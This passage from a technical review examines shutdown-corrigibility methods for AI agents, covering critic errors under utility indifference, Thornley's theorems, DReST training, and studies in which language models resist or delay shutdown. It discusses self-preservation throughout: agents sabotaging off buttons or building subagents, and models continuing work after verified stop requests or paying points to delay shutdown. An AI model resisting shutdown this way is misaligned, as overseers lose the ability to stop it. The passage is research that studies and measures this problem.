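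The sign of the critic's error determines what the agent does. If the critic estimated the value of carrying on at 8 instead of 12, each press would reduce the agent's reward by 2, and the agent would sacrifice up to 0.8 to lower the probability of a press by 0.4. If the critic overestimates the values of carrying on and shutting down by the same amount, the errors cancel.

The coffee robot example shows how much error the method can tolerate. The robot has to give up one of its 10 cups to change the chance of a press by 0.4. If e_N − e_S is the same whatever the robot does, it works normally as long as the difference is between −2.5 and 2.5 cups, a quarter of the day's output. If the robot has to give up only a tenth of a cup to interfere, the range shrinks to between −0.25 and 0.25 cups, or 2.5% of the day's output. A designer can therefore protect the button by making the robot give up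 more coffee to interfere, as well as by improving the critic.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that when an agent plans, compensating it with a more accurate estimate than its own can make things worse. In Carey's game, the faulty agent values an outcome at 54 when it is worth −50 to the human. If a better-informed critic set the agent's compensation at −50, the agent would expect to lose 104 by letting the human stop it.

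### Treating a press as a time limit

Some training programs already contain something close to a learned bonus term. Developers often cut episodes short after a fixed number of steps, so that the agent meets a wider variety of situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the critic should treat such a cut-off differently from a real ending. Its target is

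r, if the task itself has ended

r + γV̂(s′), otherwise, including when time has run out

One test used a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where each move gives a reward of -1 and each episode lasts at most three steps. A standard agent, which treats the cut-off as a real ending, learns to head for the nearer goal. An agent trained with the corrected target learns to head for the more valuable goal, even from squares more than three steps away from it. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

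The corrected agent acts as though the time limit will never stop it, which is how the coffee robot should treat its off switch. Pardo and colleagues also trained agents that can see the remaining time and count no reward after the limit. Their one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end. That is sensible if the limit is part of the task, but it also shows how an agent adapts to a shutdown that it can foresee and receives no compensation for.

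Pardo and colleagues note that their rule applies to any early stop that is not part of the task, so a designer could use it for a press. V̂(s′) then replaces the bonus. The designer needs no penalty, because the return ends at the press and excludes anything the agent earns by shutting down. This removes e_S and leaves only e_N, but it also means training never rewards the agent for shutting down well. That is acceptable if a supervisor stops the robot by hand, but not if the agent has to safely stop a building site's machinery.

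The method depends on reliable predictions, which are harder to get when a supervisor presses a stop button than when a time limit ends the episode. Time can run out almost anywhere, so other episodes continue from similar situations and provide data that corrects the critic. If a supervisor always stops the robot at the same doorway, no episode shows what would have happened next. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting situations. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the agent ignores some interruptions early in training, which directly supplies the missing episodes.

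The designer must also choose which situation the critic evaluates. If the critic's input shows that the button is down, its estimate is a guess, because no episode continues from there. The designer should give the critic the same situation with the button shown as up, which applies the intervention do(not-Press) to the critic's input.

Armstrong and O'Rourke work out a correction of this kind for empirical Sarsa. If a supervisor replaces the agent's action a with a′ in the next situation s′, the correction to the update is

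C = ηγ[Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)]

At the kitchen doorway, the coffee robot's estimates are 1 for going in and 0 for stopping. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the correction is 0.09, exactly the amount the interruption would otherwise have subtracted from the update for the hall. For Q-learning, the correction is always zero because the target never uses the replaced action.

### Rare shutdowns and inflated estimates

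If someone presses the button in 1% of 10,000 episodes, the critic has only 100 returns from which to estimate the value of shutting down. If episodes succeed half the time, the typical error from chance alone is 0.05, about ten times the error for the other 9,900 episodes. More data would reduce this error, but it would not improve the estimate for carrying on after a press, because an obedient agent never does so.

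*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how such an error survives, using an example with two end states in which the critic overestimates the worse one. An agent that looks one step ahead and starts on the left always reaches the better end, worth 10, so it never visits the worse one and never corrects the estimate. When it starts on the right, the overestimate leads it to the worse end.

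When an agent picks the highest of several estimates, that estimate also tends to be too high. If three ways of making coffee are each worth 10 cups and the critic estimates them at 8, 10 and 12, the robot picks the third and expects 12. There are usually fewer ways to shut down than to carry on, so e_S will probably be smaller than e_N, and the agent will gain from a press.

Lin and colleagues measured the overestimate in TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots. It plans a few steps ahead with a learned model of the world, then adds a critic's estimate of everything that follows. The last column applies the formula above to their figures, assuming that carrying on is worth 10 and that e_S is zero:

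| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimate | Worth of raising the chance of a press by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot standing | 4 | 15% | 0.6 |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% | 9.2 |
| Humanoid on a slide | 61 | 746% | 29.8 |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% | 86.4 |

On the last three tasks, an agent trained on compensated returns would give up all or nearly all of its work to get itself switched off. These figures probably exaggerate the relevant error, because Lin and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the returns of a simpler policy that the agent learns alongside its planner, and the planner usually earns higher returns.

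The direction of the critic's error can also vary. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 underestimated its values on a dog-running task. When trained without its planner, it underestimated them badly and gave almost the same value for every episode. An agent whose compensation was computed from that critic would avoid the button.

TD-MPC2 performs well on some tasks despite these errors. Lin and colleagues explain that planning several steps ahead reduces the weight of the critic's estimate. A planner also compares plans with one another, so an overestimate that is the same for every plan does not change which one it chooses. The same overestimate does distort compensation when the agent learns from returns, because an estimate is then compared with a real return. Good performance is therefore poor evidence that a critic is accurate enough to compute compensation.

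### Critics that stay flat

A language model's critic estimates, from the text so far, how likely the finished answer is to be correct. Researchers can check this estimate by having the model complete the same partial answer many times. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) did this for about 5,000 partial answers to some 1,000 maths problems. Critics trained in the standard way with PPO were off by 0.15 to 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A baseline that ignored the partial answer and used the average score of 40 attempts at the same problem was off by 0.164.

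Part of this error comes from the check, which used only 20 completions. When the true chance is 0.5, an average of 20 completions is off by about 0.09. But the comparison with the simple average still holds, and Chen and colleagues found the critic's estimates nearly identical to that average. The critic had learned how hard each problem was but little about how a particular attempt was going.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern within single answers. The true chance of success often jumped from one step of reasoning to the next, while the critic's estimate stayed comparatively flat and sometimes moved the wrong way. In simulated mazes, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

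A flat critic brings back the mechanical arm. Suppose a model begins with an even chance of answering correctly. Halfway through, it has either found a good approach or gone wrong, with equal probability. Its compensation after a press is the critic's estimate:

| Halfway through | Chance of success if it carries on | Compensation from an exact critic | Compensation from a flat critic |
|---|---|---|---|
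| Good approach | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gone wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A press makes no difference with the exact critic, but with the flat one, a model that gets itself stopped exactly when it has gone wrong averages 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 instead of 0.5. Holtman removed this incentive by calculating the compensation just after the press, once the agent's luck is known. A flat critic brings the incentive back because its estimate at that moment is still close to its estimate at the start. Its errors in the example are −0.4 and +0.4, which average to zero, so a designer who checked only the average error would miss the problem.

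An estimate that moves in the wrong direction is even worse. *TPPO* (2026) shows that if the critic's estimate rises between two points while the true chance falls, or the reverse, training ranks those two points in the wrong order. Compensation computed from such a critic would be highest where the model was doing worst.

Li and colleagues trace part of the flatness to the way developers train these critics. Every position in an answer gets the same target R, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. If v_t is the estimate at position t and v̄ the average over all T positions, the loss for one answer splits into two parts:

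(1/T) Σ(v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(v_t − v̄)²

The second part penalises variation within the answer. For a correct answer with estimates of 0.4 and 0.6, the loss is 0.26, while two estimates of 0.5 would give 0.25. With enough data and a separate entry for every partial answer, the critic would still learn the right values, because the average of R over many answers differs between partial answers. But a neural network has to generalise, and neighbouring positions differ by a single token, so their updates push its estimates in nearly the same direction.

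Li and colleagues' remedy is to train the critic on only three well-separated positions in each answer. This cut its error by 36% at a point 30% of the way through the answer, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, instead give the critic other attempts at the same problem, with their grades. Its predictions improved substantially, and a small model trained with it averaged 50.3% on five maths tests, against 43.5% with ordinary PPO. The policy never sees the other attempts. A designer who adds compensation only during training could use such a critic, because nobody has to compute the compensation once the model is in use.

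### Compensation in the training data

The critic may also learn from returns that already include compensation. Suppose someone presses the coffee robot's button in half of all episodes, and the estimate for shutting down is exact. The robot's total return after a press then equals the critic's own estimate, V̂. Without a press, the robot earns its true 10 cups. The critic's average target is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V̂.

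If the estimate is 10, it stays at 10. But suppose each round of training also adds an upward error of 1, for example because the robot picks the highest of several estimates. The estimate then settles where V̂ = 5 + 0.5V̂ + 1, which is at 12. In general, with an added error b and a chance p of a press, it settles at

V̂ = 10 + b/(1 − p)

If p is 0.9, the estimate settles at 20. A robot with an inflated estimate gains from being stopped, so it learns to make a press more likely, which inflates the estimate further. If every episode ends in a press, no real return corrects the critic.

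The one-step form of the cut-off rule avoids this loop. It uses the estimate for the situation where the episode stopped but doesn't update that estimate. Only episodes that continue past that point can change it.

### Sharing the estimate inside a planner

The critic's errors cancel if the agent plans with the same critic that sets its compensation. This is easiest to arrange in an agent that has a separate world model and critic. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games, uses one learned function to predict how its internal state will change and another to estimate the value of that state. Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machine intelligence also separates a world model from a trainable critic, as does TD-MPC2.

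In such an agent, the designer can add the compensation during planning. Whenever an imagined future contains a button press, the program replaces the value of everything after the press with the critic's estimate of the value of carrying on. The compensation never enters the training data, so it cannot distort the critic. If the critic overestimates the value of carrying on, it raises the values of the futures with and without a press equally.

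However, the critic's estimate may differ from the value the planner assigns to continuing. Lin and colleagues point out that TD-MPC2's critic estimates the returns of its simpler policy, while the planner chooses the actions. If the simpler policy would make 8 cups and the planner 10, a perfect critic sets the compensation for a button press at 8. The agent then has a reason to keep people from pressing the button, even though both numbers are correct. To remove this incentive, the designer has to calculate the compensation with the same search, at the same depth, that the planner uses to value an uninterrupted future.

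Lin and colleagues prove a bound under which the gap between the two policies can grow during training, because errors in the critic carry over into the next round. Their remedy keeps the simpler policy close to the planner's past actions. It takes fewer than ten lines of code, and it improved performance on the hardest tasks. It should also narrow the gap in compensation, though they did not test that.

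Planning further ahead does little to reduce the critic's influence. The critic's estimate at the end of an H-step plan has weight γᴴ, so with γ at 0.99 a planner would have to look 69 steps ahead to halve that weight. Errors in the world model build up over that many steps.

### Margins in place of cancellation

A compensating term works by making two large amounts equal, so any difference between them gives the agent an incentive. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids the need for equality by learning several utilities separately and giving the safety utilities much larger weights. For a single decision, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

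(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Each Δ is a margin, the least that the agent would lose by one kind of violation. One error is how far the agent's choices fall short of the best ones, and the other is how far its learned utility is from the true one. The chance of failure is therefore small when both errors are small compared with the margins.

This bound uses the largest error over all possible histories, but the figures for language-model critics are averages. A critic with a small average error can still be badly wrong in rare situations such as a shutdown.

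The theorem for many decisions is much weaker because it requires every margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest utility the agent could receive in one step. The weights fall from each utility to the next, so the smallest margin is less than a quarter of that maximum. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, where a reward two steps away counts for at most about 1% of its value. The theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that plans further ahead.

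### What a path-specific critic must learn

Path-specific objectives have a different problem with critics, because an ordinary critic learns from everything that follows an action, including the effects the objective is supposed to leave out.

Take the website that suggests five posts of cats or pandas, where half of users click on a cat, 40% click on a first panda, and one click on a panda makes a user an enthusiast. Suppose the designer scores the first post with the user's opinion held fixed, but uses an ordinary critic for the four posts that follow. After a click on a panda, the critic's estimate is 4 further clicks. After a click on a cat, it is 1.6, because the best plan is then to switch to pandas. A critic trained with opinions held fixed gives 0.94 in both cases:

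| First post | Score with an ordinary critic | Score with a path-specific critic |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 × (1 + 1.6) = 1.3 | 0.5 × (1 + 0.94) = 0.97 |
| Panda | 0.4 × (1 + 4) = 2.0 | 0.4 × (1 + 0.94) = 0.78 |

With the ordinary critic, the agent shows pandas, as it would if nobody had changed its objective, because the critic's estimate already includes the value of turning users into enthusiasts.

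Removing opinions from the critic's input is not enough, because the click history remains. In real data, users who have just clicked on a panda click on all the pandas that follow, and the critic can learn this pattern without any variable for opinions.

The training data have to change instead. The returns that Farquhar and colleagues define come from runs in which the delicate state follows its baseline. In bootstrapped form, with z̄ for the baseline value now and z̄′ for the next one, the update is

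V(s, z̄) ← V(s, z̄) + η[r + γV(s′, z̄′) − V(s, z̄)]

A simulator must produce both the reward r and the next robust state s′ with the delicate state set to z̄. If the baseline is frozen, z̄′ equals z̄, and the critic learns what would happen if each user's opinion never changed. The critic needs an estimate for every opinion a user might hold, because the baseline resets at each decision. If a user becomes an enthusiast for some other reason, the agent looks up the value for enthusiasts and shows pandas.

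Farquhar and colleagues did not need such a critic for their own experiments.

### Networks with no variable to hold fixed

This update assumes that the designer can tell the delicate state from the rest, which a separate world model does not guarantee. TD-MPC2 trains its observation encoder together with its world model, reward predictor and critic, so its internal state consists of learned numbers, none of which has to stand for anything a person would recognise. MuZero's internal state only has to predict rewards, values and moves. A designer can replace the value of an imagined future in such an agent but cannot easily hold a user's opinion fixed.

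Language models usually lack even that division. The policy maps the text so far to the next token, and the critic, if there is one, maps the same text to a number.

The off switch is still manageable because a stop command is a separate piece of the text, so a designer can delete it and have the critic evaluate the rest. Any complaints that led to the command stay in the text, as they should, because an intervention on the command leaves its causes unchanged.

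A reader's opinions are harder to hold fixed. If a chatbot makes someone angrier, the anger affects the wording of every later message, so deleting a single passage wouldn't remove its effect. The designer would need a second model to rewrite those messages as the reader would have written them in a calmer mood, and the critic would learn that model's mistakes in simulating the reader.

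## Whether trained indifference carries over to new situations

Developers train many language models without a critic. One common method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. Training then makes the better answers more likely. PPO does train a critic, but the finished model runs without it. In both cases, any indifference to shutdown has to be in the policy, because only the policy chooses the model's actions after training.

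An objective that gives no incentive to resist shutdown may still produce a policy that resists. Suppose the coffee robot begins training with a habit of locking its shutdown button in a cupboard on three days in ten. An exact compensating term makes every day worth 10 cups, and locking the cupboard takes no time. Both choices then earn the same return, so the policy-gradient updates average out to zero and the habit stays. If locking the cupboard means making one cup fewer, training discourages the habit, but only in situations where the robot has had a cupboard to lock. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about safely interruptible algorithms. These ensure only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, and the agent may still generalise wrongly and resist shutdown in use.

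### Counting the goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a sufficiently new situation. They assume that training picks a goal at random, with equal probability, from all the goals under which the agent's training behavior was optimal. For the agent that always found its coin at the end of the level, these goals include both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

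Rewards for situations that never came up in training can take any value without affecting the agent's behaviour in training. A goal consistent with that behaviour therefore remains consistent when those rewards are shuffled among the unvisited situations. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that agents tend to seek power if changes to their goals can easily redirect their choices. Krakovna and Kramar apply this result to shutdown.

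Suppose the robot is in an unfamiliar building, where it can switch itself off or go to one of three rooms and stay there. It collects the reward for being off once, but it collects a room's reward at every step. With γ at 0.9, the room is worth ten times its reward. The first row below is a goal that favours shutdown, and each of the others swaps the reward for being off with the reward for one room:

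| Off | Kitchen | Hall | Garden | Value of shutting down | Value of the best room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 200 |

For every goal that favours shutdown, at least three favour staying on, so at most a quarter of the goals favour shutdown. With n rooms, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on. A room counts towards n if the robot can return to it indefinitely and the robot's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. A room that takes ten steps to reach counts if γ is 0.9 but not if γ is 0.5, so the share of goals that favour staying on rises as agents become more patient.

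The result does not depend on the training reward. A compensating term changes the rewards in situations the agent visits during training and leaves all other rewards unconstrained. So if the assumptions hold, an agent trained with perfect compensation is just as likely to avoid shutdown in the unfamiliar building as one trained without it.

The assumptions are strong, and Krakovna and Kramar list them as simplifications for later work to relax. The agent must have learned a goal, and it must be unable to reach any training situation from the new one. Rewards must not be negative, since a robot that expected a loss in every room would prefer to be off.

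Thorstad objects mainly to the equal probabilities. He imagines someone who finds a pet albino snake unattended and must decide whether to steal it. If experience taught people nothing about new situations, the chance that this person would walk away would be at most one half, and it would fall with each additional option. But people who have learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will leave this snake alone too. Thorstad argues that neural networks also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and could likewise learn that they should honour shutdown requests.

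Thorstad is right that n/(n + 1) does not predict how real networks behave. But if networks do generalise from features, their behaviour in new situations depends on which features they have learned. The agent in the coin game generalised smoothly but went to the wrong place. An agent that has finished thousands of tasks and rarely been stopped may have learned to finish what it starts, and this would carry over to a new building just as easily as a habit of stopping on request. Thorstad accepts a related concern, that current training may include too few shutdown requests, but points out that the theorem does not establish it.

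*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similarly limited conclusion about such theorems in general. In many situations, no option gives the agent clearly more power than another, so the theorems predict little. The theorems are more likely to predict behaviour if an agent has a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks which preferences would make an agent interfere with its shutdown button, leaving training aside. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance that the button is pressed.

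Under the first theorem, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome after not-Press, and will try to cause one if it prefers the outcome after Press. It would be hard for an agent to be useful without meeting most of the theorem's six conditions. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of getting its preferred outcome.

The second theorem shows that useful agents will usually have a preference one way or the other. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If an agent is exactly indifferent between two options, any small improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. Many human preferences are incomplete. Someone may be unable to choose between a job in Paris and one in Rome, and still be unable to choose after the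 Paris employer adds €100 to the salary.

In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown, and for a given shutdown time it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts with an early shutdown and 2 with a late one. It must then prefer 4 facts with an early shutdown to 2 with a late one. By the same reasoning, each late outcome can tie with at most one early outcome. At most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are therefore ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

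The third theorem concerns patience. A reasonably patient agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If it expects a shutdown at the second step, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and find the 101. More patient agents will give up more. This matters for designers who, like Holtman, rely on the sacrifice to deter interference, because a more useful agent will also accept a larger sacrifice.

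One condition of the theorems is that an agent's preference between two options must not depend on which other options it has. Utility indifference violates this condition, so the theorems don't apply to it. Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise but refers to the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

### Training an aversion to interference

Another approach is to train the agent to dislike interfering with its button. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. Suppose trainers penalise a robot for standing in front of the button until it stops. It may have learned not to interfere at all, or only not to stand there, in which case it could still talk its owner out of pressing the button. Soares and colleagues had a similar worry about penalties, and the third theorem suggests that a patient agent would put a lot of effort into finding a way to interfere that its trainers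 had missed. The aversion could also be too weak, since it might outweigh every incentive to interfere during training but not a much larger one later.

Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorems describe the agent's preferences when nobody has asked it to shut down, and that a request can change what it prefers to do. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than leave it, but it would also rather drop it than disobey. Similarly, a shutdown request gives the agent evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. If the agent cares at all about what people want, defying the request also makes the outcome worse by its own standards.

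Thorstad and Thornley both accept that training will produce imperfect agents. Thorstad thinks an agent that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Thornley wants a safeguard that works even for an agent that ignores such a warning.

Experiments at Anthropic give some support to both Thornley and Thorstad. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour. The models improved on that test but not in separate audits, which is the narrow learning that Thornley fears. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. This is closer to the broad learning that Thorstad expects. How far good behaviour carries over seems to depend heavily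 on the training examples.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own proposal is to give agents incomplete preferences. They would have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens up to the shutdown. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 if the shutdown came at the same time in both cases, but it would have no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times, however many facts each contained.

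Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. A POST agent that can choose its shutdown time directly therefore picks at random, then does as well as it can in the time it has.

One worry is that an agent trained to choose at random will also choose at random whether to resist a shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that agents in the real world can rarely pick a shutdown time and can usually only make an early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley argues that, for such choices, POST and some further conditions imply a principle called Neutrality. Under this principle, if one action is better than another for some possible shutdown time and at least as good for all the others, the agent takes the better action, regardless of how it changes the probability of each time.

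An example comes from the October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents*. A language model has to summarise a legal case and can write a script that makes an early shutdown less likely:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just write the summary | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script first | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score writes the script, but a neutral model doesn't, because the script lowers its score by two points whenever the shutdown happens.

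Neutrality closely resembles the "weak indifference" condition in the example of the courier and the two kings, with early shutdown as the event. The impossibility proof therefore applies to neutrality too. A neutral agent must either have circular preferences or sometimes fail to prefer the more sensible of two bets about when it will shut down.

Neutrality also has the weakness that Carey found in utility indifference. A neutral coffee robot would still take its button apart if that gained it a tenth of a cup no matter when the shutdown came. Subagents pose a similar problem. In a discussion of the October update, one of the researchers concedes that a POST agent would build them if this looked good enough for every possible shutdown time. He expects that exact copies would be the easiest subagents to make, and these would be neutral too. He adds that a neutral agent would not give up anything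 to build subagents in secret.

### How the DReST reward works

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues use *discounted reward for same-length trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays a series of episodes that look identical to it, and in each one it can affect how long the episode lasts. Its reward for collecting coins of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in an episode of the length it chose, N is the number of earlier episodes in the series with that length, i is the episode's place in the series, and k is the number of available lengths. λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

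Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer episode, so an agent that collects every coin within reach earns the same reward for 2 coins in a short episode as for 3 in a long one. The power of λ reduces the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. It earns 1 in the first episode. In the second, it earns 0.95 if it repeats that length and 1.05 if it doesn't. An agent that always takes the long episode earns 1.95 in total, and one that picks a length at random with equal probability earns 2.00 on average. Strictly alternating would earn 2.05, but the agent can't do this because it can't tell which episode it is in. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of two or more episodes, the best policy is to choose every length equally often and collect as much as possible in each.

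DReST suits the policy-gradient methods that developers use for language models. Safe interruptibility does not cover these methods. Standard Q-learning could not learn the behaviour that DReST trains, because it always settles on the action with the highest estimated value.

### Gridworlds

The first experiments used small grids with coins, walls and a button that delays the end of the episode. In one grid, the episode lasts four steps, or eight if the agent steps on the button, and the best coin within reach is worth 2 in the short episode and 3 in the long one. Thornley and colleagues used nine such grids to train agents that choose actions from a table of probabilities. The agents learned to press the button about half the time and still collect the best coins within reach. They needed little more training than agents trained with an ordinary reward.

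A table cannot carry anything over to a new grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, therefore trained neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen. The October update gives these results after 100 million steps, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | Randomness in choice of length | Share of available coins collected |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
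| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The measure of randomness is Shannon entropy, which is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length and 1 for one that chooses between two lengths with equal probability. The last column counts only the coins available in an episode of the length the agent chose. The ordinary agents did better than the DReST agents on the training grids and worse on new ones. The researchers suspect that acting at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids.

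The usefulness measure counts only the coins available at the chosen length, so it misses a loss in performance that Thorstad calls a safety tax. Suppose a language model can deliver an analysis that scores 5 if it shuts down early or 9 if it shuts down late. An ordinary model shuts down late and scores 9. A DReST model chooses each option half the time and averages 7, yet both models get the maximum usefulness score. Even if the late analysis scored 1,000, the DReST model would still shut down early half the time. Thorstad compares this to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They expect the loss to be small in practice because deployed agents would mostly face uncertain shutdown times, but they have not yet tested this.

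### Language models that can pay to delay shutdown

The April version of the paper reported near-perfect results for one language model. The researchers later found that those results came partly from the order in which the prompts listed the options. For the October update, they used larger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason before answering.

The study trained four models with RLOO on 2,048 prompts. Most prompts offered a better or worse piece of work with an early or late shutdown. On 500 new prompts about unfamiliar tasks, the DReST models nearly always chose the better work and varied the shutdown time. Their randomness scores were between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with 0.06 or less after ordinary training. With only eight answers to each prompt, even choosing the shutdown time by a fair coin flip would have given an average score of about 0.90.

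This shows that the models learned what DReST rewards. It does not yet show indifference, because either shutdown time was free. The more informative test used 500 prompts like the one about the script, which had not appeared in training. Delaying shutdown cost the model points at either shutdown time but raised its expected score. A further 300 prompts offered only a small gain in expected score, typically 0.4 points. The table gives the share of answers that paid to delay shutdown:

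| Model | Ordinary training | DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved all four models closer to neutrality on a kind of choice they had never trained on. On the main test, it reduced how often they paid by 5 to 18 percentage points compared with the untrained models, whereas ordinary training made three of the models pay more often, though one by only a percentage point. A neutral model would never pay, yet every DReST model still paid about two thirds of the time or more. POST logically implies Neutrality for an agent that meets all of Thornley's conditions, but these networks became only partly neutral.

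The training might have made every answer more random, which would move all the rates towards 50%. The researchers argue against this because Qwen's rate on the small-gain prompts fell below 50%, and because the models still strongly favoured one answer on other questions. For instance, when paying would have brought an earlier shutdown, the models paid in at most 2.4% of answers.

The DReST models influenced the shutdown in 95% to 100% of answers when doing so improved the work at one or both shutdown times and made it worse at neither. The researchers treat this as good sense, and it is when an agent is choosing how to do its job. But the coffee robot makes the same kind of choice when it takes apart its shutdown button to make the extra tenth of a cup.

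In all these tests, the models only wrote down a choice. The researchers plan to test agents that work on real computer tasks. They suggest that developers could change existing training tasks so that an agent can affect its own running time, for example by using a command to stop or asking for more time. They also hope that POST will carry over more reliably than human values would, because POST is simple and a training program can measure a trajectory's length exactly, but they have not yet compared the two.

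### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen language models that had no special training for indifference. They gave each model a series of maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

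The resistance rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. With an instruction to allow the shutdown, it fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction applied even to unfinished work, and 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Thorstad therefore hesitates to treat the original results as strong evidence that models resist when both the request and the reasons for it are clear.

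This experiment gives models a chance to prevent a shutdown, so a high rate of resistance is evidence against indifference unless the model has misunderstood its instructions. A low rate is harder to interpret, because a model that stops resisting when told to is following an instruction. It may still give something up to delay shutdown when no instruction covers the case.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, dealt with one source of confusion by letting models check who had sent a request to stop. They inserted the request into recordings of agents at work and examined the model's next response. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a computer's command line) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, six kinds of request and ten positions in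 each of 150 recordings. A response counted as non-compliant if the model refused, asked for a delay or carried on working.

With the signature check available, non-compliance averaged 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table compares rates on Terminal-Bench with those from a smaller set of runs in which models could not check the sender. The last column shows how often each model stopped when the researchers hid a false request in a file or query result, where stopping was the mistake:

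| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Without one | Stops on a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

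Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not check and none of those it could check, so much of what looks like resistance may be caution about who is giving orders. But doubt about the sender does not explain every case, since 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. On SWE-bench, over half gave no reason.

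If models resisted to avoid losing a reward for finishing, one might expect more resistance near the end of a task. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, but on Terminal-Bench it peaked near the middle, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed.

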